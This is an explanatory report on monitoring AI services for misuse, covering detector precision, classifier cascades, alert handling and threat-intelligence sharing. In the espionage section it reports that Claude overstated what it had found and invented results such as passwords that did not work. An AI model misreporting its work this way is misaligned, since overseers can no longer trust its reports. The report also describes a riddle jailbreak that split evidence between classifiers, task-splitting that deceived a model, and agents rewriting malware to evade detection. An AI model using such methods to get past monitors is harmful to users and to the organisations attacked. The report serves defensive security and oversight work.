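Call the share of sessions that are harmful the prevalence, π, and write r for recall and f for the false positive rate. Out of N sessions, Nπ are harmful, and the monitor flags Nπr of them. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and it flags N(1 − π)f of those. Precision is the number of true alerts divided by the number of all alerts, so N cancels out:

precision = πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

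Suppose a chat service handles 10 million sessions a day, 100 of them harmful, and its detector has 95% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate. The detector flags 95 harmful sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones, so its precision is 0.9%. On a test set in which half the sessions were harmful, the same detector would have a precision of 99.9%. A vendor's precision figure therefore means little unless the buyer knows what share of the test sessions were harmful.

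Better recall would hardly help, because precision would still be only 1% even if the detector caught all 100 harmful sessions. Halving the false positive rate would nearly double precision, to 1.9%. For half the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one in 105,000 harmless sessions.

Axelsson got a similar figure for a much smaller system, a few dozen machines that produce a million audit records a day. With two intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, a detector with perfect recall needs a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 to reach 66% precision. At 1 in 1,000, there would be about 1,000 false alarms a day and precision would be 2%. Axelsson thought nobody would care about the alarms at that level of precision.

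The absence of an alarm is also less informative than it seems, because an unflagged session is likely to be safe mostly because harm is rare. In the chat service, an unflagged session has about a one in two million chance of being harmful, but even without a monitor the chance would be only one in 100,000.

### Adding a second reviewer

The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a detector that uses little compute screens everything and a slower, more accurate reviewer examines only what the detector flags. If a language model with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate reviews the chat service's alerts, it keeps about 86 true alerts and 100 false ones. Precision rises to 46%, while overall recall falls to 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

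This calculation optimistically assumes that the screen and the reviewer make independent errors. The reviewer's 1% may come from tests on ordinary sessions, but the false alerts it receives are the harmless sessions that look most like attacks, such as a security student's homework. If it wrongly keeps 10% of those, 1,000 false alerts remain and precision is only 8%.

A shared blind spot is harder to notice. Suppose neither the screen nor the reviewer can read a certain cipher, and five of the 100 harmful sessions use it. The screen misses those five, so the reviewer never sees them. Overall recall is 90%, better than before, because the screen has already missed five of the ten sessions the reviewer would miss. But an attacker who discovers the cipher will get through every time. The same reviewer wouldn't find the problem by checking a random sample of unflagged sessions, so the operator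 needs a different kind of reviewer for that check.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a cascade of classifiers that Anthropic built to stop its models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version had one classifier for prompts and another for answers, and red-teamers (people hired to attack the system) found ways to split the evidence between the two. In one illustration, the prompt is a riddle about making "winter's breath" from "sun's fire" and "sea's gift", and the model answers in the same terms. The clues in the prompt point to hydrochloric acid, but the answer looks harmless to a classifier that hasn't read them.

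Anthropic therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which reads the answer together with the prompt while the model is writing. This increased the computation the safeguard needed by 50%, so the researchers looked for ways to run the classifier less often.

In the final system, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 during every exchange. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a classifier fine-tuned from a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. About 5.5% of traffic gets that far. The system then combines the two scores:

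final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Anthropic can set the probe's threshold low because a false alarm uses some computing time but doesn't by itself lead to a refusal.

A cascade uses an average of roughly c₁ + q·c₂ compute per exchange, where c₁ is the compute for screening an exchange, c₂ is the compute for a full review, and q is the share of exchanges that the screen sends on. An intermediate version screened exchanges with a language model about a third the size of the reviewer and sent on about 10% of traffic. It therefore used about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute of a full review, 77% of it for screening. A probe uses almost no compute, so using one as the screen reduces the total to about 0.055, an eighth as much.

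| System | Cost compared with the earlier version | Serious vulnerabilities found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate prompt and answer classifiers** | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| **Exchange classifier** | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| **Small model, then classifier** | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| **Probe, then probe and classifier** | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

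A serious vulnerability here means an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer. The final system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities. In about 1,700 hours of trying, nobody found an attack that worked on all eight questions.

The evidence for lower cost is much stronger than the evidence for better protection. At the earliest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also changed the questions and the bounties between some rounds. The final system seems to be no weaker than its predecessors, at a small fraction of the cost.

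The 0.05% refusal rate comes from scoring real traffic for a month in December 2025. It includes justified refusals, so the rate of wrong ones is somewhat lower. On a service with 10 million exchanges a day, 0.05% would be 5,000 refusals, and if only 100 exchanges were harmful, at least 98% of the refusals would be mistakes. That may be acceptable, because a wrong refusal usually deprives one user of one answer and takes no reviewer's time.

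The experiments also suggest that a probe and a language-model classifier share fewer blind spots than two language-model classifiers do. The probe and the Haiku classifier agreed less about which jailbreak attempts looked dangerous, and combining them stopped more attacks than combining the two language models. The training data was largely the same, so the likely reason is that the probe uses activations while the classifiers use text. Cunningham and colleagues chose the weights for each pair on the same data they tested it on, which somewhat inflates the measured gain.

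### Action against accounts

Blocking one message does little to stop a user who can rephrase it and try again. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a system that combines a conversation monitor with action against accounts to counter cybersecurity misuse.

The conversation monitor is also a cascade, but it screens by topic. A fast classifier checks whether the content concerns cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower reasoning model assigns the response to a category in OpenAI's threat taxonomy. The main categories are low-risk help that an attacker could misuse, high-risk help such as complex exploitation techniques, and plainly harmful actions such as stealing credentials from someone else's system. The category determines whether the user may see the response. Screening by topic makes sense because a topic is harder to disguise than an intention, but it also sends every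 defender's work to the reasoning model.

When an account collects enough flags, OpenAI examines it more closely with automated analysis and sometimes human review. It may then warn the user, restrict the account's access to the strongest cyber capabilities, or suspend or ban it. For customers whose data it has agreed not to retain and who haven't enrolled in its trusted-access programme, OpenAI relies on classifiers that block individual high-risk messages.

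Counting flags by account filters out random errors very well, but not errors that cluster in particular accounts. If a detector flags 0.1% of harmless sessions at random, an account with 100 sessions has about a 1 in 6,500 chance of collecting three flags. A professional security tester, however, might trigger the detector in 10% of sessions and would almost certainly collect three flags over 100 sessions. Heavy use causes a similar problem, since an account with 10,000 ordinary sessions would collect about ten flags by chance. A threshold should therefore depend on how much the account is used.

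OpenAI calls account-level enforcement a "relatively coarse-grained tool" and has two ways to limit the harm to legitimate users. Legitimate defenders can verify their identity and join a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber. Companies that build products on OpenAI's API can attach an identifier for each of their own users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the product's other users.

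Network security teams have long had to decide how many flags to wait for before acting. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is expensive because so many are false, while ignoring signals makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" as a compromise. Waiting is suitable when someone's requests to a chatbot become slightly more harmful each week, but it is a poor policy when an agent has just found an administrator's password.

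### Severity levels and responses

An alert needs a severity level, a person who must respond, a deadline, and an action that follows if the deadline passes. A company that runs coding agents might use levels like these:

| Level | Example | Who hears | Time to decide | If nobody decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Low** | An agent repeats a failing command 50 times | The agent's owner, in a weekly report | A week | Keep the log |
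| **Moderate** | An agent tries to reach a site outside its approved list | The agent's owner | The same day | Slow the agent and require approval for outside connections |
| **High** | An agent uses a credential that nobody gave it | The on-call security engineer and the owner | 30 minutes | Pause the run |
| **Critical** | An agent starts copying model weights to an outside server | Security, research and a senior manager | None, because software acts first | Shut down the run and revoke its credentials |

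The last column matters most when staff are busy or unsure. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule of this kind that OpenAI adopted after the July 2026 incident. Its most severe alerts page researchers and security engineers, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. In June, before the rule was in place, on-call staff received a correct alert but advised that the run could continue.

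OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting a problem. An agent could therefore keep working for about an hour before anyone stops it, even if everyone meets their targets. According to SecurityWeek, OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored.

The milder responses are useful because they do little harm when the alarm is false. Logging preserves evidence but prevents nothing. Slowing an agent limits damage that builds up over many calls, but it doesn't stop a single destructive command. The accounting agent that got stuck in a loop made about 15,000 calls and ran up a bill of $50,000, or about $3.33 a call, so a cap of 500 calls an hour would have limited the first hour's loss to about $1,700.

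Asking for approval works well for actions that are rare and hard to undo. If an agent requests approval 60 times a day, people will start clicking "yes" without reading, and the approval step will offer little protection.

Pausing an agent keeps its state, so a reviewer can inspect the run and let it continue if nothing is wrong. But programs the agent has started may keep running, so the operator also has to freeze the whole machine and suspend the agent's credentials. A full shutdown is appropriate when the agent could interfere with a pause, although it may destroy evidence unless the operator copies the machine's memory and disk first.

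Restarting a paused agent also needs a plan. An OpenAI incident write-up describes an ordinary infrastructure fault in which an automatic safeguard paused some scheduling operations while other software kept queuing changes based on outdated information. When the pause ended, all the queued changes ran at once and disrupted several models for about 30 minutes. An agent could cause a similar problem when it resumes, so it should first check the current state of its files and discard old instructions.

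Operators should also decide in advance who may stop a run and who may restart it. OpenAI's revised plan covers both. The on-call engineer should be able to pause a run without asking the team that owns it, because that team has the strongest reason to want it finished. The decision to restart can wait for someone more senior.

### Automatic stopping or human judgment

The choice depends on the cost of each mistake. Let p be the probability that an alert is real, H the harm that a stop would prevent, and S the cost of stopping harmless work. An automatic stop is worthwhile on average if pH is greater than (1 − p)S, which means

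p > S / (S + H).

Suppose H is $20,000. If a wrong stop costs $50, the operator should stop automatically whenever the alert has more than a 0.25% chance of being real. Even the chat service's first detector meets that standard, with a precision of 0.9%. If a wrong stop costs $500, the minimum rises to 2.4%, so the operator should wait for the second reviewer, whose alerts are real 46% of the time.

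Asking a person before stopping avoids some wrong stops but lets harm continue while they decide. Suppose the $20,000 of harm builds up evenly over eight hours, and a person who never errs takes half an hour to decide. For an alert with a 46% chance of being real, waiting costs an average of 0.46 × $1,250, or $575. If a wrong stop costs $500, stopping immediately costs an average of 0.54 × $500, or $270, so the software should act first. If a wrong stop costs $5,000, stopping immediately costs $2,700 and it is better to wait. But if all the harm happens within seconds, waiting costs $9,200, so the software should act first even when a wrong stop costs $5,000.

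These figures are invented, and the harm from a severe incident is very hard to quantify. The calculation still shows why a single rule for all alerts works badly. It also favours pausing automatically and asking a person afterwards, since a wrong pause does little harm if it is lifted quickly.

The National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois already automates a response of this kind. Yang, Chen and colleagues report in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* that since 2020 its security team has used a router that handles some alerts without human involvement, for example by blocking the internet addresses involved. An address blocked by mistake is usually easy to unblock.

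Stopping can also be very expensive. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on new models for two weeks after the July incident, according to The Stack. Management made that decision, and few companies would let a detector make it. OpenAI nevertheless says it eventually wants fully autonomous shutdown for severe problems. Autonomous shutdown is reasonable for a single run, provided the operator has measured how often the alarm is wrong.

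Human reviewers make mistakes too, so a recall figure that leaves out their errors is too high. If reviewers wrongly dismissed one true alert in five, for example, the chat service would lose about 17 of its 86 true alerts, and overall recall would fall from 85.5% to about 68%.

### Alert fatigue

People stop responding to alarms that are usually false. Axelsson cites a 1948 observation that an intruder does best to tackle an electronic alarm during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms. In 2000, Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security and relied instead on studies of places such as power stations and paper mills.

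For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who worked in security operations centres, which monitor organisations' networks for attacks. Fourteen agreed that their tools often produced false positives, and two disagreed. The researchers also interviewed 21 practitioners at seven centres and warn that the tedium of checking alarms can lead to burnout and eventually desensitisation.

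Hackers stole customers' card data from Target, an American retailer, in 2013. Target had recently installed a $1.6 million detection system, which spotted the malware. Staff in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had switched that feature off. Alahmadi and colleagues say that switching off automatic responses is common, because frequent false alarms make security centres reluctant to let software take any action that might disrupt business. False alarms can therefore weaken both human and automatic responses.

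Yang and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts generated at the supercomputing centre between 2018 and 2022. The centre's nine-person security team received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. If all nine had spent an eight-hour shift only reviewing alerts, they would have had 11 seconds for each one on the quietest days and two seconds on the busiest. Only about 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. The centre runs an unusually open network, so other organisations' figures may be lower.

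At least 27% of the alerts came from attacks that failed, and 49% were "benign triggers". In a benign trigger, the detector correctly identifies its target, but the cause is legitimate, such as an old version of Java that the organisation has to keep. This may explain why security staff in an earlier interview study said that false positives weren't a major concern. Alahmadi and colleagues found that practitioners distinguish benign triggers from alarms raised when no security event occurred.

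Each problem needs a different remedy. If a detector correctly reports that an agent is scanning a network, but the scan is part of an approved security test, retraining the detector won't help. The monitor needs access to the record of approved tests. For failed attacks, the operator can often block the source automatically and review only the totals.

Grouping related alerts can help even more. In one attack that Yang and colleagues describe, a compromised server tried to log in to other machines 1,069 times and set off as many alerts. An analyst needs to see these as one case with a count. An AI agent that retries a blocked command hundreds of times would also flood the analyst with alerts.

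*The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) finds that exceptions added to silence noisy alerts accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. An exception for one agent's unusual network traffic may still be in place a year later, when the agent has new tools and a different job. Giving every exception an owner and an expiry date would make that less likely.

Fewer alerts wouldn't solve everything. Four of the 11 successful attacks in Yang and colleagues' study were undetectable from the network alerts. An operator that raises its thresholds to reduce its staff's workload could miss more attacks.

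The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) suggests measuring fatigue partly by the false positive rate and the share of alerts left undecided. An organisation sets a limit for each, and exceeding either counts as fatigue. A manager can see these measures worsening before a serious alert goes unread. They won't reveal a reviewer who closes every alert after a glance, so it also helps to stage a few attacks.

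### Choosing a threshold that reviewers can handle

An operator can set its alarm threshold by working backwards from the time its reviewers have. If an agent's run takes ten minutes to check and each person can review for six hours a day, one reviewer can handle 36 alerts a day. The chat service's cascade produces about 186 alerts a day, which would take slightly more than five reviewers. Without the second stage, there would be about 10,100 alerts a day, which would take about 280 reviewers.

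To set the threshold, the operator runs the monitor with alerts turned off for a few weeks, records the scores, and picks the score that would have produced a manageable number of alerts on a busy day. A busy day is a better guide than an average one because attacks and software faults both tend to produce alerts in bursts.

Reviewers also need spare time to meet a deadline. In the simplest queueing model, where alerts arrive at random and review times vary widely, the average time from alert to decision is

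t / (1 − u),

where t is the average review time and u is the share of the reviewer's time that alerts take up. With ten-minute reviews, one reviewer takes 20 minutes on average when busy half the time, 50 minutes at 80%, and 200 minutes at 95%. To average 30 minutes, the reviewer can be busy only two thirds of the time, and many individual alerts will still take longer. Several people sharing a queue do better than this, and severe alerts should go to the front.

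Operators can set a lower threshold if analysts review alerts faster. *ContextBuddy* (2025) tested an AI assistant that points analysts to the relevant features of a network alert. With one version, the average time per alert fell from 187 to 142 seconds, which would let the same staff handle about a third more alerts, and accuracy rose from 65% to 87%. Participants using this version recognised false positives 54% of the time, while unaided participants never did. Another version didn't improve accuracy. The experiment was small, but it suggests that operators should test an assistant on false alerts as well as real ones.

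A threshold set to match what the staff can review may not catch enough harm, so the operator should check its recall on known attacks. If recall is too low, the operator can hire more reviewers or set two thresholds. With two thresholds, the system pages a person for the highest scores and responds to middling ones with something minor and reversible, such as slowing tool calls or asking the user to confirm. In the chat service, if each of the 10,000 daily false alerts delayed a harmless user by 20 seconds, users would lose about 56 hours a day in total, but no reviewer would be needed.

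## Turning an attack into usable threat intelligence

When reviewers confirm an attack, the operator can block the accounts responsible, but other companies are still exposed to it. To warn them, the operator has to turn its logs into a record they can search for.

In a hypothetical case, provider A runs a language model and notices that 412 accounts have sent 61,000 very similar prompts in nine days. Each prompt tells the model to act as a senior tax accountant, work through a client's figures and justify every step before giving a total. Each account averages about 16 requests a day, which is ordinary use, but their combined activity looks like distillation, which means training one model on another's answers.

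### Confirming the finding and removing private data

Provider A first has to rule out innocent explanations, such as a training course that gave hundreds of accountants the same template. Analysts would check how the accounts are connected. If 380 of them were opened within two days and paid for with the same nine virtual cards, a training course is a poor explanation.

The account holders may also be victims. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes attackers who steal API keys, the credentials that programs use to reach a model, and do their own work with the stolen keys. Their activity then appears to come from the keys' owners. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys. If Provider A shared the names on such accounts, it would be accusing people whose keys had been stolen.

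Analysts then extract details that another provider could match in its own logs, such as the wording of the template, the email domains, the IP addresses and the timing. Account numbers don't help other providers, because each provider issues its own.

The prompts also contain real people's tax figures. An analyst can remove them by comparing several hundred prompts from different accounts and keeping only the words that appear in nearly all of them. A person should still read the result, since a client's name could recur too. Hashing an email address gives it only limited protection, because a recipient can hash a list of likely addresses and look for matches.

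Mistakes in writing up an attack can expose people who had nothing to do with it. Anthropic found that some Chinese AI labs had fed their own users' conversations into Claude, including names, company data and working credentials. An analyst who pasted those prompts into a shared record would have passed the credentials on to every recipient.

Finally, someone describes the method in words: hundreds of new accounts, paid for with a few cards, send the same prompt template with different figures and collect the model's reasoning. Recipients can still use this description after the attacker rewrites the template.

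### The record, field by field

The usual format is STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a standard language for threat intelligence that software can read. According to OASIS (2021), the standards body responsible for it, members approved version 2.1 in June 2021, and the work grew out of specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security. A STIX record is an object of a set type, such as an indicator, a campaign or a threat actor, and other objects describe the relationships between them. Provider A's indicator might look like this:

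| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `type`, `spec_version` | indicator, 2.1 | Tells software how to read the rest |
| `id` | "indicator--" and a long random number | Lets others refer to this exact record |
| `created_by_ref` | The identifier of Provider A's own record | Shows whose judgment this is |
| `created`, `modified` | November 3, 2026; November 5, 2026 | Shows which version is newest |
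| `name` | Tax-reasoning template reused across accounts | A label for analysts |
| `description` | The method in words, and a note to run the pattern on prompts | Covers what the pattern can't express |
| `indicator_types` | malicious-activity | Separates attacks from mere anomalies |
| `pattern_type` | pcre (a common language for text patterns) | Names the language of the next field |
| `pattern` | `(?s)senior tax accountant.{0,300}justify every step` | The text to look for |
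| `valid_from`, `valid_until` | October 25, 2026; December 3, 2026 | The period when a match means something |
| `confidence` | 80 | How sure Provider A is, from 0 to 100 |
| `object_marking_refs` | TLP:AMBER+STRICT | Who may see the record |
| `external_references` | The matching technique in MITRE ATLAS | Connects it to similar attacks |

*STIX2.0 to STIX2.1 changes* notes that version 2.1 made `pattern_type` compulsory. This is useful here because STIX was designed for computer networks and has standard objects for files, internet addresses, domains and user accounts, but none for prompts. Provider A could define an extension for prompts, but only recipients whose software supported it could use the record automatically. More recipients could use a plain text pattern, as long as somebody reads the note that explains where to run it.

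It should be clear which claim a confidence level applies to. Provider A might be 80% sure that the template indicates organised copying but only 30% sure which company is behind it. The 30% figure belongs in a separate object linking the campaign to a suspected actor, because otherwise a recipient could think Provider A is 80% sure of the company's involvement.

The expiry date is optional in STIX, and an indicator without one never expires. EclecticIQ's *STIX 2.1 indicator*, part of the documentation for a commercial intelligence platform, describes the two validity dates as the estimated start and end of the threat. An expiry of about 30 days is a guess for a template, and Provider A can extend it or revoke the record. An internet address may soon belong to somebody else, so even a day may be too long.

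### Marking it, sending it and writing a rule

The Traffic Light Protocol, or TLP, is a set of labels for who may see a piece of information. FIRST's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, the official text from an international association of incident response teams, defines four labels, and AMBER has a stricter variant:

- **RED:** only the individual people who receive it.
- **AMBER+STRICT:** only the recipient's organisation.
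- **AMBER:** the recipient's organisation and its clients, as far as they need it in order to act.
- **GREEN:** the wider community, but not the public.
- **CLEAR:** anyone.

CIRCL's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) version 2*, a guide from Luxembourg's incident response centre, gives a security warning to a whole sector as an example of GREEN and a public advisory as an example of CLEAR. Provider A has a good reason to choose AMBER+STRICT, because a cloud company that received the record under plain AMBER could pass it to its clients. Those clients might include the people copying the model, who would only have to reword the template to avoid detection.

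According to CISA (2023), the US cybersecurity agency, FIRST published the current labels in August 2022, replacing WHITE with CLEAR and adding AMBER+STRICT. STIX 2.1 came out a year earlier, so its built-in markings use the older labels, and AMBER+STRICT needs an extension. A sender should check that recipients' software reads that label correctly. The labels are also only instructions to the recipient and can't prevent anyone from forwarding the record.

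TAXII is the companion protocol for sending STIX records between computers. Provider A puts the record in a collection on a server, and each authorised recipient's software checks periodically for new records. If the software checks only once a day, the recipient may get an address hours after the attacker has stopped using it.

Provider B, which receives the record, shouldn't block people based on it alone. It can first run the pattern over last month's prompts without acting on the results. Say the pattern matches 240 accounts, of which 190 belong to accountants who took the same course. Provider B then counts a match only if the account is in a group of at least ten that are less than 30 days old and share a payment card or an address. That leaves 46 accounts, and reviewers confirm 41. If those 41 are the only real cases among the 240, precision has risen from 17% to 89%.

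Provider B can report the match back as a "sighting", another STIX object. The sighting is good evidence that the template is in use elsewhere, but it should add little to Provider A's confidence about who is behind it, because Provider B was searching for what Provider A had described.

Recipients usually get too many records to test each one by hand. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, reports that one security company, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week to its sharing group. Brown also warns that recipients still have to judge the evidence, its limits and its relevance to them. At that volume, software has to do most of the sorting, and it can't do this well if senders leave the confidence and expiry fields blank.

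### Which indicators last

The security analyst David Bianco proposed the "pyramid of pain" in a 2013 blog post and added its lowest level, file hashes, in 2014, according to SOCRadar, a threat intelligence company. The pyramid ranks indicators by how much trouble an attacker has when defenders start blocking them. Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, from the company where Bianco then worked, adds that the order also reflects the defender's effort. Hashes and addresses are easy to collect and load into security tools, while methods are harder to identify and apply. With examples from AI services, the levels look roughly like this:

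| Level, from easiest to hardest to change | Example | What the attacker has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **File hash** | A malicious package that a coding agent installed | Change one byte |
| **Internet address** | A proxy that fake accounts connect through | Switch to another, often automatically |
| **Domain name** | A website selling fake access to a model | Register a new one |
| **Traces in logs and on machines** | A reused prompt template | Reword it |
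| **Tool** | A ready-made framework for running attack agents | Rebuild it or learn another |
| **Method** | Spreading one copying job over hundreds of accounts | Find another way to get enough answers unnoticed |

Accounts aren't in the original pyramid, but they belong near addresses. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a reseller that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one as Anthropic banned it.

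AI has made the lower levels even less durable. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reports that Google investigated a theft of thousands of credentials that took less than six hours from planning to execution. The attacker's agent changed its own internet addresses without human help. It also worked from inside a victim's cloud service, so some of the traffic came from legitimate addresses. Blocking those addresses might have cut off the victim's customers, and a defender who received the list the next day would have been too late to stop the theft.

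Attackers' tools used to last longer, but that may be changing. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware. If the products did, the agents rewrote the malware until they no longer did. Anthropic thinks capable attackers may now, at least in theory, get around detections faster than defenders can write them. A prompt template is even easier to replace than malware, because a model can produce a hundred paraphrases in a minute.

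Attackers' methods have stayed useful as threat intelligence for longer than their addresses. In November 2025, Anthropic published one group's method of running autonomous attacks, and by September 2026 it had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated. Any addresses from the original campaign would probably have been useless long before then. But methods also match legitimate work, such as approved security tests.

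### Failures with no signature and no patch

Researchers can usually reproduce an ordinary software flaw. They give it an identifier, the developer releases a patch, and anyone who installs the patch is protected from that flaw. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, argues that this system doesn't fit agents, because there is no patch to issue or identifier to publish when a model finds and uses access it shouldn't have.

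One reason is that the same agent may, by chance, misbehave on one run and not on the next. The behaviour may also depend on how the user worded the task, which tools the agent had and what it had just read, so there is often no fixed string to match. The developer can retrain the model, but that may change other behaviour, and a customer of a hosted model can't retrain it.

Some parts of an incident can be fixed. The intruders at Hugging Face used two ordinary software weaknesses, which the company fixed, and an operator can always revoke a permission. But there is no patch for the agent's tendency to look for a way around an obstacle.

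An operator can share a test instead of a signature, specifying the task, the tools, the permissions, the model version, the limit the agent crossed and how often it did so. The recipient has to run the test enough times to see the failure. If an agent crosses the limit in 2% of runs, there is a 67% chance that 20 runs will show nothing, and the recipient needs about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

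Krell expects the most valuable information to come from near misses. If an agent tries to connect to a forbidden server and fails, nobody is harmed and the company has no reason to publish anything, but another company running a similar agent may have left that connection open.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google publish

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can all read what attackers asked their models to do. Google also investigates break-ins at the victims' end through Mandiant, so its reports can describe what attackers left on the victims' machines.

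Some of Google's findings are unusually easy to act on. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published on November 16, covers a suspected North Korean group that targeted cryptocurrency companies. The group altered the settings file of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, so that the program downloaded a backdoor when it started, according to Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*. The group also created GitHub access tokens named after Microsoft Copilot. Any company can search its repositories for unexplained changes to that file and check who created any tokens named after Copilot.

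Google also found a server running exploit_agent, a system that compared software before and after an update, worked out which weakness the update fixed, and attacked sites that hadn't installed it. No human took part in those stages. Coin Insider's *Google Warns of Increasingly Autonomous AI-Powered Cyberattacks* reports that such systems can produce recognisable network traffic and leave forensic evidence, which makes some of them easier to detect.

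OpenAI's recent reports are mostly about covert influence campaigns, and their natural readers are social media companies and journalists. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably from China, under the headings of actor, behaviour and impact. It includes hashtags and screenshots of posts, but no list that software could load. OpenAI put the second group's activity in the lowest category of its reach scale because the posts got almost no response.

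A report of October 8 covers more successful campaigns. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI banned accounts behind a Russian front organisation in Latin America, which it rated Category 5, and an Iranian campaign that had placed almost 100 articles under invented names. Editors can search their archives for those names. A monitor that looked only for propaganda would probably have missed most of the Russian activity, because the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports to a superior. Those reports are weak evidence of success, since the operators had an obvious reason to exaggerate.

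Anthropic's September report covers the widest range of cases, from espionage to fraud. In one case, a studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps where about three quarters of the profiles were AI personas. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Anthropic published the operation's domains, an internet address and the identifiers of two apps. It also told Apple and Google how the apps got past their reviews, details it had little reason to make public.

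Anthropic observed that address in April and published it in September, so blocking it now would probably achieve little. It is still useful for searching old logs, if the company kept them.

The most common complaint about these reports is that outsiders can't check them. The National (2026) quotes an X user who responded to the September report by writing that "Anthropic says more stuff that cannot be verified". This is largely true, because the main evidence is private conversations. But some cases have outside support. In July, Microsoft had already described the Russian group's technique of attacking people through hotel Wi-Fi.

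### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that a handful of the intrusions succeeded. Over ten days, it mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations. It published the report in November.

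The attackers told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs, such as scanning a network or checking a password, each of which looked legitimate on its own. Claude did an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step.

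Anthropic says it eventually detected the attack because the activity was sustained. At its peak, the operation made thousands of requests, at several per second, which is faster than any person could type. The report doesn't give the rule or threshold that triggered detection, so other providers can't copy it. They can conclude only that they should score whole accounts over time as well as single requests.

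A company defending its network could learn from the report that the attackers relied on common open-source tools, and that it should look for fast sequences of scanning, password testing and data collection. But it couldn't check whether this group had been inside its systems, because the report lists no addresses, domains or file hashes and doesn't name the victims. It would know only if Anthropic or the authorities had told it.

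Anthropic had some reason to withhold indicators, since publishing live ones might have warned the attackers or exposed victims. That reason was weaker two months later, and even expired addresses would have let thousands of companies search their September logs and given outsiders something to compare with their own evidence.

Claude's own reports were unreliable in this case because it often overstated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that didn't work. Counting break-ins from its summaries would have overestimated the damage, so investigators needed to confirm each one from another source.

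### The distillation campaigns of 2026

On February 23, 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of them. Anthropic noticed the campaigns because the volume, structure and focus of the prompts differed from normal use. DeepSeek's accounts also sent synchronized traffic and shared payment methods.

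To work out who was responsible, Anthropic compared IP addresses and request metadata. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic detected MiniMax's activity before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

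The September report covers further campaigns by seven labs, with these figures for five of them:

| Lab | Period in 2026 | Exchanges observed | Rough daily average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alibaba** | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| **Moonshot** | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| **DeepSeek** | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| **Zhipu** | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
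| **Xiaomi** | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Alibaba's total alone is more than nine times the figure Anthropic gave for all three labs in February. Better detection may explain some of that increase.

Per-account limits would have caught very little of this. Over one ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 accounts, an average of fewer than six per account per day. Bans didn't stop the labs for long. When Anthropic shut down a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba moved to a second pool. Some of those accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so an address from that pool would have identified only the reseller, not the lab. Anthropic now tries to trace accounts to an organisation before acting, so that it can act against all of them together.

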